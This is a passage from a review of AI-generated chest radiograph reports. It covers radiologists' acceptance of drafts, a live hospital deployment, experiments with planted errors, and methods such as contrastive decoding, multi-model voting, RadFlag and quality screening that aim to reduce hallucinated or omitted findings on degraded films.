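A second study by Hong and colleagues tracked how readers changed as they gained experience with KARA-CXR. Five radiologists read 756 films, according to Radiology Business' *Radiologists see significant reduction in reading times with AI-generated reports*. Their reading time fell from 25.8 to 19.3 seconds by the end, and the share of drafts they approved unchanged rose from 54.6% to 60.2%. They approved 68.9% of drafts on normal films and 52.6% on abnormal ones.

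Rising acceptance could be a sign of over-reliance, but it could equally mean that the radiologists had learned which differences in wording were not worth correcting, or that the later films were easier. Hong's group say that the greater readiness to approve drafts did not necessarily affect diagnostic accuracy, and they call for prospective studies of how continued exposure changes what readers will accept. To settle the matter, researchers would need to know how many of the additional approvals were for drafts with real errors.

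Nearly all the favourable results for chest films in these studies come from one line of models. Soombit.ai now offers AIRead, AuntMinnie lists the same company as the developer of KARA-CXR, and Lim and colleagues identify the model in Hong's earlier work as an early version of AIRead. Their results for the other four models suggest that readers could have far more to correct in another company's drafts.

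### Drafts in a working hospital

Northwestern Medicine in Chicago has tested AI-drafted reports in live patient care. In an earlier study by its researchers, *Generative Artificial Intelligence for Chest Radiograph Interpretation in the Emergency Department*, emergency physicians rated AI drafts about as highly as radiologists' reports and higher than reports from an outside teleradiology service. Emergency physicians use these reports, but they are less likely than thoracic radiologists to notice a subtle error.

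The later deployment ran across a 12-hospital system from November 2023 to April 2024. The model produced a draft within seconds of the examination, using the film, one earlier study, the reason for the examination and the radiologist's name. Huang and colleagues compared 11,980 reports that radiologists wrote using the drafts to an equal number that the same radiologists had written before. Of the reports written using drafts, 82% were on chest films.

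Among radiologists who used the generated drafts, average documentation time fell 15.5%, from 189.2 to 159.8 seconds. A control group of radiologists who did not use them showed no change over the same period. For a typical chest film, the radiologists' edits amounted to 31% of the draft's word count, though some of those edits were probably stylistic.

The final reports appeared to be as accurate as before. Radiologists reviewed 800 reports, half from before the deployment and half from during it, without knowing which had started as drafts. They found no significant difference in clinical accuracy, or in the frequency of omissions and extraneous content. Radiologists later had to correct 16 reports from before the deployment with an addendum, and 17 from during it.

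This study is the best evidence that radiologists can work with drafts safely in ordinary practice, but it is weaker evidence that they can do so with poor films. Addenda record only errors that somebody noticed, and they were so rare that they probably captured a small fraction of all errors. Agreement among the peer reviewers was only fair, so small differences were hard to detect. Radiologists selected the draft as a template in their reporting software, so they may have avoided it on films that looked difficult. The study did not assign drafts at random or compare results by image quality.

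The same team also used software to search the unedited drafts of reports on 97,651 films for any unexpected pneumothorax that needed urgent attention. The software ran in the background without alerting the doctors. It flagged 78 films, and the radiologists' final reports confirmed a pneumothorax in 56 of them. The other 22 were apparent fabrications. That is a very small number for so many films, but the software ignored any pneumothorax that the draft described as small or that the patient's doctors would have expected.

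Omissions were more common. The software missed nine of the 33 pneumothoraces in the final reports that met the criteria and led to a call to the patient's doctors. In eight of the nine, the radiologist described the pneumothorax as "small", "suspected" or "uncertain", while the draft reported no significant pneumothorax.

In these eight cases, the radiologist expressed doubt about a finding, but the model wrote the usual definite statement that it was absent. This resembles what the theory predicts when visual evidence is weak. A small pneumothorax on a sharp film could produce the same pattern, however, so the cases do not prove that poor image quality was the cause.

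Some of the drafts could also have prevented harm. One patient went home from the emergency department with a large pneumothorax that the preliminary human reading had missed, and the hospital called the patient back six hours later. The software had flagged cases like this within seconds.

### Drafts with planted errors

In *The Impact of AI Assistance on Radiology Reporting*, Acosta, Dogra and colleagues (2024) tested whether readers catch errors by putting known errors into draft reports and counting how many the readers left in. One certified radiologist and two residents read 20 chest CT scans. GPT-4 wrote the drafts from the original reports and added one to three errors, including false findings and omissions, to half of them. For comparison, the readers also worked from a standard template that described a normal chest.

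Median reporting time fell from 573 to 435 seconds with the drafts. An independent radiologist then checked the signed reports for clinically significant errors and found about eight in the 30 reports that began as drafts (an average of 0.27 per report) and about eleven in the 29 that began as templates (0.38 per report). The difference in errors was not statistically significant.

The readers probably corrected many of the planted errors. About 15 of the 30 assisted readings should have started from a draft with at least one planted error, but only eight significant errors of any origin remained. However, some planted errors may have been too minor to count as significant, and eight errors are far too few to compare faulty and correct drafts reliably. Four authors work part-time for a2z Radiology AI.

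The experiment made the readers' task easier than it would be with a degraded scan. The software highlighted every abnormal finding in a draft, true or false, so fabrications were easy to see. Omissions had no highlight and looked like ordinary reports of normal findings, but the comparison template also left out every abnormality. The study therefore could not show whether a draft that omits a finding is worse than starting from a blank page.

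The planted errors were also unrelated to the images, because GPT-4 worked from text. A draft could report an effusion on a scan that plainly showed none, and the reader could catch the error by looking at the scan. Errors should be much harder to reject when a model misreads a blurred film or mistakes a skin fold for the edge of a lung, because the reader sees the same blur or fold.

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes a larger experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that suggests how much a reader can be swayed by wrong advice. In it, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The suggested category was correct for all of the first 10 mammograms, which established trust in the system, and wrong for 12 of the next 40.

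| Readers | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even very experienced readers were wrong more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. The effect is large, but the setting was artificial because the researchers invented the suggestions, the errors were frequent, and each suggestion was a single category on a fixed scale. A full report contains more statements to check, but also more detail that might help readers notice a mistake.

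It is still unknown whether fluent prose makes the problem worse. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes it as plausible that confident wording would make readers more trusting, but none of the studies it identified tested this directly. Lim's raters show that experts can call a report clear and still mark it as seriously wrong. However, they had been asked to look for errors and had no queue of other films to read.

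Poor films could increase errors in signed reports both by making the model invent more findings and by making radiologists less likely to correct them. Suppose a model invents an effusion in 5% of drafts on clear films and radiologists leave 20% of these uncorrected. The false effusion then reaches 1% of signed reports. If the model invented an effusion in 10% of drafts on poor films and radiologists left half uncorrected, it would reach 5% of signed reports, a fivefold increase even though the model's error rate only doubled.

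## Trials of ways to reduce or catch the errors

Radiologists may be least able to correct a draft when the film is poor, so it would be better to prevent the errors, or flag them before anyone reads the draft. Researchers have proposed many ways to do this but have tried few of them on degraded images. The main exceptions are a training method tested on films that were poor when taken, and a correction tested on simulated faults, though only for question answering. Any effect of the other remedies on poor films has to be inferred from how they work.

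### Training on good and poor films together

*Radiology Report Generation for Low-Quality X-Ray Images* argues that training on a simple mix of good and poor films can teach a model to use signs of image quality as clues to disease. Its dual-loop method tries to prevent this. At each step, the software randomly divides the standard, mild and severe groups of films into a support set *S* and a query set *Q*. It makes a trial update to the model's weights that lowers the loss on *S*, then measures the loss on *Q* using the updated weights. Training minimises the loss on *Q*:

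$$\min_\theta\; \mathcal{L}\big(Q;\ \theta - \alpha \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(S;\theta)\big)$$

Here *θ* stands for the weights and *α* for the size of the trial update. The gradient ∇*L* is the direction in which changing the weights raises the loss fastest. When *α* is small, the objective is approximately:

$$\mathcal{L}(Q;\theta) - \alpha\,\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(Q;\theta)\cdot\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(S;\theta)$$

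The last term contains the dot product of the two gradients, which is positive when they point in similar directions and negative when they point in opposing ones. Training therefore favours weights at which an update that helps on, for example, standard films also helps on severely degraded ones. The paper assumes that gradients from disease are similar across quality levels and that gradients from noise are not. But a shortcut that works at every quality level, such as inferring a pneumothorax from a chest drain, will also produce similar gradients, so the method will not discourage it.

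The table compares R2GenGPT without and with dual-loop training.

| Films | Precision | Recall | Label F1 | RadGraph F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.337 → 0.334 | 0.254 → 0.259 | 0.275 → 0.277 | 0.279 → 0.280 |
| Mild | 0.353 → 0.411 | 0.288 → 0.298 | 0.291 → 0.321 | 0.255 → 0.269 |
| Severe | 0.320 → 0.323 | 0.274 → 0.274 | 0.275 → 0.277 | 0.269 → 0.275 |
| Auxiliary | 0.329 → 0.388 | 0.280 → 0.293 | 0.286 → 0.307 | 0.263 → 0.267 |

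The paper's text gives the improved precision on mild films as 0.461, but its results table gives 0.411. Both versions of the model wrote reports on the same films, so differences in prevalence cannot explain the change. If the averages described a single finding, the table's figures would mean about 19% fewer fabrications on mild films (34% with a precision of 0.461) and 1% fewer on severe ones. Omissions did not rise on any of the four sets, which is unusual among these remedies. But the method barely helped on the worst films, perhaps because training cannot restore detail that a film never recorded.

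It is also unclear whether the baseline model was trained on the same poor films. If it was not, the gains could come from the extra training data rather than the dual loop. EKAGen, which did not have this training, had a precision of 0.437 on the auxiliary films, higher than R2GenGPT's 0.388 with it.

### Steering the choice of words with a classifier

Other methods leave the model's weights alone and change how the software picks each word. Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2025), in *CCD*, used an image classifier to guide the report model, a method they call clinical contrastive decoding. The classifier examines the same film and gives each of 14 findings a probability *s*. The software adds the findings above 0.5 to the prompt as a list *c*, then averages the model's log-probabilities with and without that list:

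$$z_t = \tfrac{1}{2}\log P(r_t \mid v, u, r_{<t}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\log P(r_t \mid v, u, c, r_{<t})$$

This step is meant to reduce omissions. To reduce fabrications, the software also adjusts the scores of the words that name each finding, using the bias:

$$b = \log\frac{s}{1-s}$$

The group limits *b* to the range ±log 10 and in effect adds half of it to the score, so the classifier can make a finding's name at most about 3.2 times more or less likely relative to other words.

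On MIMIC-CXR, the method raised MAIRA-2's RadGraph F1 from 16.23 to 19.01 (out of 100) and its F1 over 14 labels from 10.57 to 16.02. RadGraph F1 rose by 28% on IU X-Ray but by only 4% on CheXpert Plus, a set of Stanford films. Removing either step lowered both scores, but F1 does not show whether each step reduces the error it is meant to reduce.

The main experiments did not separate good films from poor ones. On a film with no usable detail, a well-calibrated classifier would give each finding a probability equal to its prevalence. A finding with a prevalence of 29% would then have a negative *b*, making its name about a third less likely, and the names of rarer findings would become less likely still. That should reduce fabrications and increase omissions. But the classifier reads the same poor film, and if a skin fold misled it into giving a pneumothorax a probability of 0.9, the software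 would put "pneumothorax" in the prompt and make the word three times more likely.

Zhang and Meng's group also tested visual contrastive decoding, which Leng's group developed using noisy photographs. The method compares the model's output for the original image with its output for a distorted copy and favours words that depend on the clearer version. For MAIRA-2, it raised the 14-label F1 to 15.47 but lowered RadGraph F1 slightly, to 15.90. It would probably help less on a degraded film, because the original would already resemble the distorted copy.

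Idoko and colleagues tested another proposed remedy, adding similar patients' reports to the prompt, and found that it more than doubled the share of drafts with unsupported findings. They designed a module to make better use of the retrieved reports but do not claim that it works.

### Correcting the image features

Along with RobustMed-Bench, Xu and Yang's group proposed a correction that needs no retraining. It relies on their finding that a model's image encoder produces different features for clean and noisy scans. They took 100 pairs of clean and artificially degraded images and grouped the features at each layer of the encoder into eight clusters for each type of image and fault. For a new scan, the software finds the closest cluster at each layer and takes a majority vote across the layers to identify any fault. If the vote is for a fault, the software shifts the features slightly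 in the direction from the noisy examples to their clean counterparts.

The group tested this on Qwen2.5-VL-7B with simulated faults. Accuracy on closed questions was as follows.

| Fault | Intact | Degraded | Degraded, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-ray, patient movement | 88.89% | 80.56% | 87.50% |
| CT, sparse view | 73.48% | 59.85% | 63.14% |
| CT, low dose | 73.48% | 65.91% | 67.92% |
| MRI, patient motion | 77.05% | 70.49% | 75.41% |
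| MRI, aliasing | 77.05% | 54.10% | 60.26% |
| MRI, banding (stripes from radio interference) | 77.05% | 75.41% | 77.00% |

The correction helped with every fault, but it recovered most of the loss only for movement and for banding, which had done little harm. The almost perfect X-ray result probably reflects a gain of only five correct answers, since the percentages fit a set of 72 questions. Accuracy counts false alarms and missed disease together, so the effect on each is unknown.

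The method can correct only faults it has examples of, and it assigns each scan one fault, although a bedside film can have several. It also cannot recover anatomy that lies outside the image. Shifting the features of an unreadable film towards those of clean films might even remove the signs that it was unreadable. Pairs of original and retaken films could provide real examples, but the patient's position often changes between the two, so they would differ in more than the fault.

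### Draft length as a warning

In HalluCXR, Wang and Li tested whether output length alone could predict a hallucination. They measured this with the area under the curve, which is the chance that a randomly chosen output with an error is longer than a randomly chosen one without. It was 0.782 across all models and reached 0.908 for InternVL2.

These figures mostly reflect differences between the three kinds of request. Yes/no answers were short and often right, while differential diagnoses were long and nearly always wrong. For the open-ended descriptions, the only outputs that resemble reports, the area under the curve was 0.645. The best overall cut-off was 745 characters, but all five text-writing models averaged more than 1,200 characters per description, so this cut-off would flag most of their drafts.

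Length is also a poor guide to omissions. If a model writes a short, normal report for a blurred film, the draft will pass the length check even if the patient has a large effusion. Wang and Li did not test length on degraded films.

Another recommendation is to replace descriptions with yes/no questions where possible, because error rates were 55 points lower on average. However, much of that gap comes from checking one finding instead of 12.

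### Requiring several models to agree

Wang and Li also combined their six models, counting a finding only if enough models reported it. The table converts their published rates into approximate error counts for 12 findings on 100 films, using the mix of findings in their sample.

| Rule for reporting a finding | Fabrications | Omissions |
|---|---|---|
| Any one model reports it | 342 | 20 |
| At least two | 155 | 48 |
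| At least three | 56 | 86 |
| At least four | 8 | 117 |
| Vote weighted by calibration | 103 | 58 |
| Vote weighted by each model's record on that finding | 52 | 84 |

The headline reduction of 84.8% compares the last row with the first, whose rule accepts anything that any of the six models reports. Few hospitals would use such a lenient rule. Moving from the first row to the last also raised the share of real findings omitted from 12.4% to 51.9%. Weighting by calibration gave the best F1, at 0.563, but still omitted more than a third of the real findings.

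Voting works best when models make different mistakes. Suppose that each of six models falsely reports a certain finding on 10% of the films without it. If their errors are independent, three or more models will report the finding on only 1.6% of those films. If the same artefacts cause the errors in all six, the models will all report it on the same 10%, and voting will remove none of the errors. Wang and Li found that the models' errors were moderately correlated on average, and very strongly for Gemini 3 Flash and LLaVA-NeXT. A degraded film could strengthen the correlation, since every model receives the same blur, but Wang and Li did not test this.

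### Comparing several drafts of the same report

*RadFlag* (Zhang, Sambara and colleagues, 2024) also looks for errors, by comparing several drafts of a report from the same model. The model generated a main draft with little randomness and several more with greater randomness. GPT-4 then counted how many of the extra drafts supported each sentence of the main one, and RadFlag flagged sentences with too little support. The group used 300 other reports to set a cut-off that would flag no more than about 5% of accurate sentences.

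RadFlag was tested on 208 reports that MedVersa generated for MIMIC-CXR images. A sentence counted as a hallucination if the reference report did not fully support it, so the count also included errors of severity and location. Of the sentences that RadFlag flagged, 73% were hallucinations, but it caught only 28% of all hallucinated sentences. It performed best on devices and bones. For the lungs, heart and pleura, it flagged about as many accurate sentences as hallucinated ones.

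RadFlag can also withhold a whole report if it flags too many sentences. The 57 reports it withheld had an average of 4.2 hallucinations, compared with 1.9 in the 151 it accepted. Withholding 27% of the reports therefore removed about 239 hallucinations and left about 287 in the accepted reports.

Deleting flagged sentences reduces fabrications but can also remove real findings. RadFlag does little about existing omissions, because it can only flag sentences that appear in the draft, and it counts any extra draft that does not mention an effusion as support for "no effusion".

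Zhang and Sambara's group tested the method on ordinary films, but the cause of the error indicates how it would probably behave on degraded ones. For example, the software could sample ten extra drafts and flag any finding that appears in fewer than six.

| Cause of the fabrication | Share of drafts with the finding | Chance that it escapes the check |
|---|---|---|
| No usable detail, prevalence of 29% | 29% | 4% |
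| Film looks like a bedside film, prevalence of 60% | 60% | 63% |
| Artefact that strongly resembles disease | 90% | over 99% |

Comparing drafts should catch random guesses but miss consistent misreadings. Consistent errors seem to be a problem on poor images, because agreement between repeated answers in MedQ-Deg did not fall as far as accuracy.

*A Benchmark for Hallucination Detection in VLMs for Gastrointestinal Endoscopy* (Lawal, Oli and colleagues, 2026) reports a case in which a detector based on contradictions between samples rated a wrong answer as safe. Lingshu-32B was shown a picture of the caecum, where the large bowel begins, and answered "colon" in eight of ten samples and correctly in the other two.

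One study tested nine detectors on 4,392 questions about endoscopy images. RadFlag's area under the curve ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across five models, where 0.5 is chance. At 0.37, the wrong answers usually had more support among the samples than the right ones. VASE, which also samples answers to slightly altered copies of the image, averaged 0.48. Most of the tests used short answers about a different kind of image, so they do not show that RadFlag fails on chest reports, but they are a strong reason not to assume that it works on unfamiliar images.

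ReXTrust was the best detector, with areas under the curve of 0.80 to 0.93. *ReXTrust* (2024) introduced it for radiology reports. It uses the model's internal activations, which commercial models rarely expose, instead of the model's wording. It had an advantage in the comparison because Lawal and colleagues trained it on images from the same collection as the test images, with labels from the same software that later scored the answers. RadFlag had no such training. A version of ReXTrust trained on clear films might also do worse on noisy ones, because the model's activations could be quite different.

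### Rejecting poor films before drafting

Software can also check the film's quality first and refuse to draft a report if it is too low. LRRG's quality grader could do this, although its developers' check on retake pairs did not show that it detects poor films. *From Augmentation to Synthetic Evidence* (2026) includes a prompt that asks MedGemma to assess whether an image shows a recognisable chest, whether enough of it is visible to assess, and how visible it is on a scale from 0 to 4. It specifies that disease, devices and portable positioning are not faults in themselves. This is sensible because a check that treated signs of illness as poor quality would reject films of the sickest patients. However, the prompt is meant to screen images for datasets, and whether MedGemma declined in Hao and Floresca's tests depended on the order of the options.

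A refusal prevents fabrications and omissions in the draft, but it also discards some useful drafts and leaves the radiologist to write the report without help. LRRG's grader put 22,840 MIMIC-CXR films in the severe group, and only 11% had the "no finding" label. R2GenGPT's precision and recall were about the same on severe films as on standard ones, so refusing the severe films would hardly have improved its averages and would have removed drafts for many patients with disease.

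In *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report*, Mall, Nekrasov and colleagues (2026) describe a similar check in Harrison.ai's own system, which rejects inputs it identifies as unlike its training data. They don't report how many unsuitable films it catches or how many good ones it refuses. When they gave the model a synthetic X-ray of an apple inside a human chest, it accepted the image as genuine, called the apple a left breast prosthesis, and remained highly confident when challenged.

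The model's confidence score was lower for another unusual image, Röntgen's X-ray of a hand from the 1890s. It was 0.76, compared with 0.79 to 0.82 in the report's ordinary examples after a correction for misleading attention patterns. The model answered correctly, and the question was also unusual, so the lower score may not reflect image quality. Such a small difference in a single image would not justify setting a cut-off. Mall and colleagues describe the score as uncalibrated and the results as early and qualitative.

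### Writing that a region cannot be assessed

Refusing to report on a whole film is wasteful when only part of it is unreadable. If a film cuts off the left lung base, the model could describe the rest and write that the left base cannot be assessed. Developers could create training examples by cropping complete films and replacing the sentences about the missing region. The model would make fewer false statements about hidden anatomy, but it might also learn to write that a region cannot be assessed when a finding there is visible. The usual scores would discourage this change because they give no credit for admitting uncertainty.

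The model should also write "cannot be assessed" because the film lacks the necessary detail, not just because the finding's probability is intermediate. Suppose that any wrong statement carries a penalty of 1 and "cannot be assessed" carries a penalty of 0.2. The expected penalty is lowest if the model denies findings with a probability below 0.2, reports those above 0.8, and writes "cannot be assessed" for the rest. On a film with no usable detail, a well-calibrated model would then write "cannot be assessed" for support devices, which have a probability of 29%, but would still write "no pneumothorax", because pneumothorax has a probability of 4%. That denial would be right 96% of the time without any evidence from the film.

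Penalizing a missed pneumothorax ten times as heavily would solve this case, because the expected penalty for denying it would rise to 0.4. A more direct solution is to train the model to assess whether the relevant part of the lung is visible, separately from how likely the disease is. Confidence-based detectors have the same weakness, since a model can be rightly confident that a rare disease is absent even when the image could not have shown it.

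Two examples in Harrison.ai's report show how such wording can go wrong. In one, a draft by its system stated that the lung bases were "incompletely imaged" but also reported small effusions on both sides. The reference report described an effusion only on the right and did not mention incomplete imaging. In the other, MedGemma-27B answered "Cannot be determined from this image" when the reference answer was a Hill-Sachs deformity, a dent that dislocation leaves in the top of the upper arm bone. A trial of this remedy would need to count both the errors that warnings prevent and the unnecessary warnings on readable films.
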